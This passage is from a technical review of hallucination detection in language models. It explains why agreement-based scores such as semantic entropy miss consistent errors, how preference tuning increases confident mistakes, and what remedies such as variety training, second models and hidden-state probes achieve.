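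The first ranking probably still holds when the clustering works. Three studies support it, and the benchmark that contradicts it applied semantic entropy to option letters and other answers poorly suited to an NLI model. The remaining rankings depend on the model, the task and the baseline, so they need testing on each new system.

The AUROC of the same score on the same dataset varies widely between studies. Kuhn and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.83 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA, while Hoche and colleagues reported an average of only 0.577. This difference is larger than most differences between methods within a single study.

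## When agreeing answers are wrong and differing answers are right

An uncertainty score calculated only from a model's answers is equally low whether the model gives the same wrong answer every time or the same right one. The opposite failure occurs when a question has several good answers and the model is scored as uncertain because its correct answers differ. Most of the promising remedies for either failure use information from outside the samples.

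### Why no formula can fix this

Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia 90% of the time and Sydney 10% of the time. Asked for the capital of Turkey, it names Istanbul 90% of the time and Ankara 10%. Canberra is right and Istanbul is wrong, but any score based on agreement treats them alike:

1. The score depends only on the displayed answer, the samples and the verdicts on which of them match.
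2. Whether two answers match doesn't depend on which of them is true.
3. Both questions therefore produce each pattern of matches equally often. A split of nine to one is as likely for Turkey as for Australia, so no threshold can reliably accept Canberra and reject Istanbul.

The true agreement rate is 0.9 for both displayed answers, and the semantic entropy is 0.33 for both questions. Drawing more samples only makes the estimates of these numbers more precise. A better comparison tool doesn't help either. Hoche and colleagues point out that their encoder learns whether answers agree, not whether they are true, so it correctly groups repeated errors. Removing false splits between these errors can even make them look more certain.

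The argument doesn't cover scores that use other information. The model's hidden states and its replies when asked to check its answer may differ between the two questions even if the answer probabilities are the same. If the comparison model has learned the capital of Turkey, that could also affect its verdicts.

Agreement can still be useful, because the argument concerns individual pairs of questions, whereas AUROC is an average over many pairs. In the invented test of 1,000 questions, 30 wrong answers had the same perfect agreement as 470 right ones, but the AUROC was still 0.835. Agreement predicts correctness on average whenever a model repeats its right answers more often than its wrong ones, which is usually the case, even for hard problems. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.85 for agreement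 among samples on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics.

### How often models repeat their errors

Tan and colleagues counted consistent errors on trivia and science questions in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. The errors that remain in a larger model are therefore harder to detect by sampling. The largest of these models dates from 2024, so the trend may not extend to current frontier models.

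They also tested how well different scores detect each kind of error. Each test set combined right answers with only one kind of error. The table gives AUROC averaged over two datasets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on the other.

| Score | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
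| Answer's own probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost from the definition. If all samples agree with a wrong answer, its entropy is zero, and a right answer can at best tie with it. The AUROC is then half the share of right answers with unanimous samples, so 92% unanimity would give 0.46. (A few of the individual results are slightly above 0.5, so the entropy probably came from a separate set of samples.)

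The other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't force those scores to fall. Consistent errors also have fairly high token probabilities, and the model often labels them correct when it checks its own answer. They are harder to distinguish from right answers even with the hidden states.

### A test on confident answers only

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models on 22,267 trivia questions. They counted the wrong answers that had an average token probability of at least 0.95. Each base version gave 38 to 104 such answers, while each tuned version gave 560 to 2,061.

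To see whether these errors persisted, they sampled ten more answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. In 68.4% of cases, the model kept repeating the same wrong answer. The table shows how this changed with temperature for 1,000 of the errors. Each cell lists the result for Mistral 7B, then Qwen3-8B. The last column is the AUROC of agreement among the samples.

| Temperature | Error persisted | Right answer appeared | AUROC |
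|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94% / 96% | 1% / 1% | 0.512 / 0.506 |
| 0.5 | 83% / 87% | 4% / 3% | 0.528 / 0.511 |
| 0.7 | 68% / 72% | 7% / 6% | 0.535 / 0.516 |
| 1.0 | 44% / 50% | 12% / 11% | 0.548 / 0.525 |

An AUROC of 0.535 or 0.516 is barely better than guessing, but the detection test included only answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95, 500 of them wrong and 500 right. Agreement largely measures how much probability the model gives an answer, so this selection removes most of the variation that makes agreement useful. In the high group of the invented test, for example, the AUROC of agreement is exactly 0.5.

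The selection lowers any score related to the answer's probability. But the probability itself still reached 0.661 for Mistral and 0.723 for Qwen in the same test, so agreement also lost information that the probability contained. Ten samples can hardly distinguish an answer with probability 0.97 from one with 0.99.

Huang and colleagues also selected the errors in a way that makes them likely to persist. They sampled with top-p 0.9, which leaves the model only one choice whenever the most likely token has a probability of at least 0.9. Their paper is unclear about whether 68.4% is a share of the errors or of the sampled answers.

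Confident errors made up only 5% to 16% of each tuned model's wrong answers. Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned ones. The 0.51 probably comes from confident answers only. It can't apply to tuned models in general, since Lamb and colleagues found 0.755 to 0.849 for a tuned Qwen model on TriviaQA.

The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because the paper's tables conflict. In one table, the base version of Mistral 7B answers more questions correctly than the tuned version (52% against 42%). In another, the tuned version is ahead on both datasets. The large increase in confident errors appears in both tables.

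### What a wrong majority consists of

When most samples agree on a wrong answer, there are two possible explanations. The model may simply have a stable preference for that answer, so that independent draws keep producing it. Or the samples in a batch may resemble each other more than independent draws would. Zhang, Tang and colleagues separated the two by simulation:

1. They took questions that a model had answered in several runs, each with many samples.
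2. For each run, they used the other runs to estimate how often the model gave each answer to that question.
3. They drew simulated samples independently from these estimates.
4. They compared the agreement in simulated and real runs, using only runs in which the most frequent answer was wrong.

For five open models with 9 to 122 billion parameters, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. The remaining agreement in the mathematics runs might come from preferences that shift between runs. The GPT-4.1 data also came from a different sampling procedure, so the lower percentages may not reflect a difference between the models.

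For the open models, a wrong majority is therefore expected when the model's most probable answer is wrong, and drawing more samples would make that majority more stable. A model's average accuracy does not show this problem. If GPT-4.1 had been equally accurate on every science question, the simulated vote would have been wrong in less than 1% of runs in three of the four settings. It was actually wrong in 42% to 60% of runs, because the model's most probable answer to many questions was wrong.

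In long answers, an earlier mistake can create such a preference, which is probably why Chakrabarti found lower semantic entropy on false claims that followed another false claim. The model's token entropy halved within one token after the first false claim, while its disagreement with a larger model took three to five tokens to halve. Disagreement with the larger model can therefore remain high after the model's own uncertainty has fallen.

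### How instruction tuning narrows the samples

A base model learns to predict text of all kinds, so its probabilities reflect the variety of that text. Instruction tuning trains it on good answers to requests, often with one target answer per request, so the model learns to put more probability on that answer. Preference training goes further by rewarding a larger gap between a preferred and a rejected answer.

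Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, minimises

−log σ(βΔ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here Δ is how much training has increased the log probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and β is a positive constant. The slope of this penalty never reaches zero, so training always pushes Δ higher, even if the model has no information about which answer is true. Huang and colleagues conclude that Δ grows without limit. In practice the slope shrinks quickly, and at βΔ = 5 it is only about 1% of its initial size.

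They followed one Llama 3.1 8B model through its published training stages, ending with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. First-token entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are for the answer's first token.

| Stage | First-token entropy | Confident right answers | Confident wrong answers | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
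| Base model | 3.63 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Instruction tuning | 2.82 | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| Preference training | 2.15 | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.94 | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Much of the increase in confident errors comes from greater confidence overall, since confident right answers also became almost four times as common. But the error rate among confident answers more than tripled, so confidence became a weaker sign that an answer was right. The chat format explains only part of the increase. When Huang and colleagues gave three tuned models a plain question-and-answer prompt, the models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions.

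Capping the gap in DPO is one possible remedy. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral made 2,409 confident errors without the cap and 1,559 with it. After a single pass, the cap reduced them only from 1,630 to 1,591. The cap therefore mainly prevents damage from unusually long training.

### Training and sampling for variety

Another approach is to train the model to vary its answers. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) first observed that Llama 3 8B gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its errors on SQuAD. They then fine-tuned three models on several phrasings of each right answer. In a second version, they used DPO to make the model prefer a varied list of answers to a repetitive one.

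The training examples vary only in wording, in the hope that the model's answers will also vary in meaning when it is unsure. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy, averaged over three models and three datasets, and the average accuracy on TriviaQA, where accuracy changed most.

| Training | AUROC | Accuracy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.712 | 65% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.736 | 55% |
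| Fine-tuning on varied phrasings | 0.749 | 58% |
| DPO for variety | 0.746 | 66% |
| Varied phrasings, then DPO | 0.761 | 58% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced almost two-thirds of the gain from varied phrasings. Both methods also made the model less accurate. The extra errors may have been easy to detect, which would raise AUROC without catching any of the original consistent errors. The result from DPO for variety alone is more convincing because detection improved without this loss of accuracy.

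There is also some direct evidence that training for variety exposes errors. With a threshold set to accept 80% of right answers, fine-tuning on varied phrasings reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 33.7% to 19.0% on Natural Questions, and from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD. About one wrong answer in five still passed. The method also requires retraining the model, which users of most commercial models can't do.

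The sampler in Park and Cho's *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* leaves the model unchanged and discourages answers that mean the same as earlier ones. This finds rare meanings with fewer samples, but the limit argument still applies, because the model's underlying probabilities are the same for the right and the wrong answer in the example.

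Rephrasing the question can reveal an error that depends on the wording. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (Song et al., 2025) combines rephrased questions with a new clustering method and reports better detection than strong existing methods on SQuAD and TriviaQA. However, rephrasing would probably not reveal a popular misconception. If a model consistently answers that Istanbul is Turkey's capital, asking for the "seat of government" may not change its answer. Testing the method only on consistent errors would show how well it detects them.

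### Asking a second model

A second model can disagree with an error that the first one always repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* similarly reports that when a model's own samples agreed, other models disagreed with its wrong answers more than with its right ones. This paper's method needs only text from a few models of similar size.

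Zhang, Tang and colleagues cite a less encouraging result from an audit of more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, so their errors are far from independent. This is compatible with the 9.6%, which also counts questions that the second model answered correctly.

Disagreement can also come from the second model's own errors. Suppose the first model answers 1,000 questions with unanimous samples, and 900 of the answers are right. The second model repeats 10 of the 100 errors and contradicts the other 90. If it is wrong on 20% of the 900 questions the first model got right, it also contradicts 180 right answers. The system flags 270 answers, only a third of which are wrong. The error rate among the 730 answers that both models support is 1.4%, compared with 10% for all 1,000.

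Tan and colleagues gave the first model's answer to the second model and trained a probe on the second model's hidden states to predict whether the answer was right. Combining this probe with one on the first model raised the average AUROC for consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83 when training and test questions came from different datasets.

Larger second models helped more. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, the AUROC was 0.825 with its own probe, 0.836 to 0.845 after adding a 3-billion-parameter model, and 0.869 to 0.879 after adding a 70- or 72-billion-parameter model. With the 72-billion model, the best combination did not use the first model's probe. If a model that much larger is available, it may be simpler to use it to answer the question. The smaller improvement from 3-billion models is better evidence that a different model adds something beyond greater knowledge.

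### Signals inside the model

Hidden states can contain information that the samples don't. Huang and colleagues trained probes on 4,000 confident answers, 2,000 right and 2,000 wrong. The probes separated the two with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.82, depending on the layer and the version of Mistral. The training and test answers came from the same datasets, so the probes would probably do worse on new topics, as Tan and colleagues' probes did.

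A simpler signal is the entropy of the model's final token probabilities, which requires no extra samples or training. On confident answers, it had an AUROC of 0.686 for Mistral and 0.732 for Qwen. When Huang and colleagues used it to reject 20% of confident answers, accuracy rose modestly, from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen.

Sampling did worse when Huang and colleagues required each method to keep at least 97% of right answers. Voting over ten samples removed 6.8% of the confident errors, and none of the five methods they compared removed more than 8.3%. For such errors, checking the answer against a reliable document is more promising than any further analysis of the model's answers.

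### When several answers are right

Suppose someone asks a model to name a moon of Jupiter, and ten samples give Ganymede four times, Europa three times, Io twice and Callisto once. All ten answers are correct, but their semantic entropy is 1.28, higher than the 0.90 for the Australian example, and the greedy answer "Ganymede" has an agreement of only 0.4. A system with an agreement threshold of 0.6 would withhold this correct answer.

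*Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) proposes a different score for such questions, the probability that the model gives an adequate answer. A classifier labels each sample adequate or inadequate, and the score is the share labeled adequate. With a perfect classifier, the score is 1.0 for the moons and 0.6 for the capital of Australia. But the classifier has to determine which answers are adequate, which is much harder than deciding whether two answers match. A classifier that can do this can also check the displayed answer directly, and would reject "Sydney."

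The problem also affects ordinary test sets. Li, Dai and Li suggest that semantic entropy did less well on Natural Questions with two of their models because some of its questions have several valid answers, which end up in separate clusters. Training for variety can make this worse. It raised the entropy of right answers as well as wrong ones, though by a smaller amount.

Differences in detail create a milder version of the same problem. Dong and colleagues' logical graphs reduce it by counting a general answer as support for more specific ones, but this can overcorrect. If nine samples are "1998" and one is "1 October 1998", the graph entropy is zero, although a user who sees the full date needs to know that only one sample supports the day.

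A more specific prompt often prevents these failures. Asking for Jupiter's largest moon, for example, leaves only one right answer. For questions meant to be open, such as a request for a gift idea, agreement is the wrong measure.

### Missing knowledge and unclear questions

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more training or a search could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself and would remain even for someone who knew all the facts. For example, the answer to "What is the capital of Georgia?" is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the US state, and only the person asking can settle which they mean.

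One way to separate the two is to compare several models. The entropy of their averaged answers is the sum of two parts:

total entropy = average entropy within each model + disagreement between models.

The table applies this to two models, using natural logarithms.

| Question | First model | Second model | Total | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Georgia | Half Atlanta, half Tbilisi | Half Atlanta, half Tbilisi | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
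| Capital of Australia | Always Canberra | Always Sydney | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Capital of Turkey | Always Istanbul | Always Istanbul | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The split works for Georgia, where the question is unclear, and for Australia, where at least one model lacks knowledge. It fails for Turkey because both models make the same mistake. With only one model, there is no "between" part to calculate, so its samples can't show why they differ. A model that doesn't know the answer might say Canberra half the time and Sydney the other half, and the score would be the same as for Georgia.

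Researchers disagree on what to call the spread of one model's samples. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* treats it as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, while Dong and colleagues describe what they measure as epistemic. *Position* (2025), which argues that uncertainty quantification needs reassessment, lists conflicting definitions of epistemic uncertainty. One defines it as the number of models that fit the data, and another as how much those models disagree. If only two models fit and they give opposite answers, uncertainty is low by the first definition and high by the second.

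When sampled answers differ, a system can decide how to respond by having a language model list the possible meanings of the question, rewrite the question for each meaning and sample again. If the answers are all Tbilisi for Georgia the country and all Atlanta for the state, the original question was unclear and the system should ask the user which one they meant. If the answers still vary within a meaning, the model probably lacks knowledge. This check depends on finding the right meanings, and it doesn't help with questions that have several right answers under a single meaning.

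### Disagreement is not the same as unreliability

Several researchers have argued that the field's terminology overstates what its methods can do. Joseph Hoche and co-workers titled their May 2026 position paper *Semantic Uncertainty Measures Disagreement, Not Reliability*. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and call mainstream uncertainty quantification "just unsupervised clustering". They argue that semantic entropy sorts answers into clusters explicitly and that the Laplacian scores do so implicitly. Clustering can show how well separated the groups are, but not which group is correct.

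They add that the questions ranked most uncertain differ from one score to another. For Qwen2.5-32B on a set of science questions, about 24% of the questions in the top tenth by semantic entropy were also in the top tenth by the Laplacian eigenvalue score, compared with 10% expected by chance. This overlap is surprisingly small, since both scores measure the spread of sampled answers. Ties may explain part of it, because a strong model's samples are often unanimous and the choice among equal scores is then arbitrary.

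Their central point is sound, since it restates the limit argument. Some of their other claims are weaker. They include P(True) among the clustering methods because the model's hidden states form separate groups for high and low values of P(True). But the model computes P(True) from those states, so some separation is unavoidable, and it doesn't show whether P(True) is higher for correct answers. AUROC uses correctness labels, so a score based on agreement does badly if the model's consistent answers are often wrong, which counts against their claim that current evaluation rewards self-consistency. Their recommendation to test scores separately on confident errors is good, because an average over all errors can hide complete failure on that group.

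Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations and never claimed that it would detect every error. In the University of Oxford's announcement of their results, *Major research into 'hallucinating' generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, Farquhar says, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." He adds that the most dangerous failures are those in which a system is confident and systematic.

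The reply addresses the charge of overstating what semantic entropy can do, but it doesn't establish how well the method detects confabulations. The main semantic entropy experiments counted every wrong answer as an error, including consistent ones, so the published AUROC of 0.790 covers both errors the method can detect and errors it can't. The method probably performs better on confabulations alone, as Tan and colleagues' tests suggest with an AUROC of 0.88 for inconsistent errors. A user who sees only a high confidence score can't tell which kind of error it rules out, so a system that displays the score should explain that it measures how consistently the model answers.
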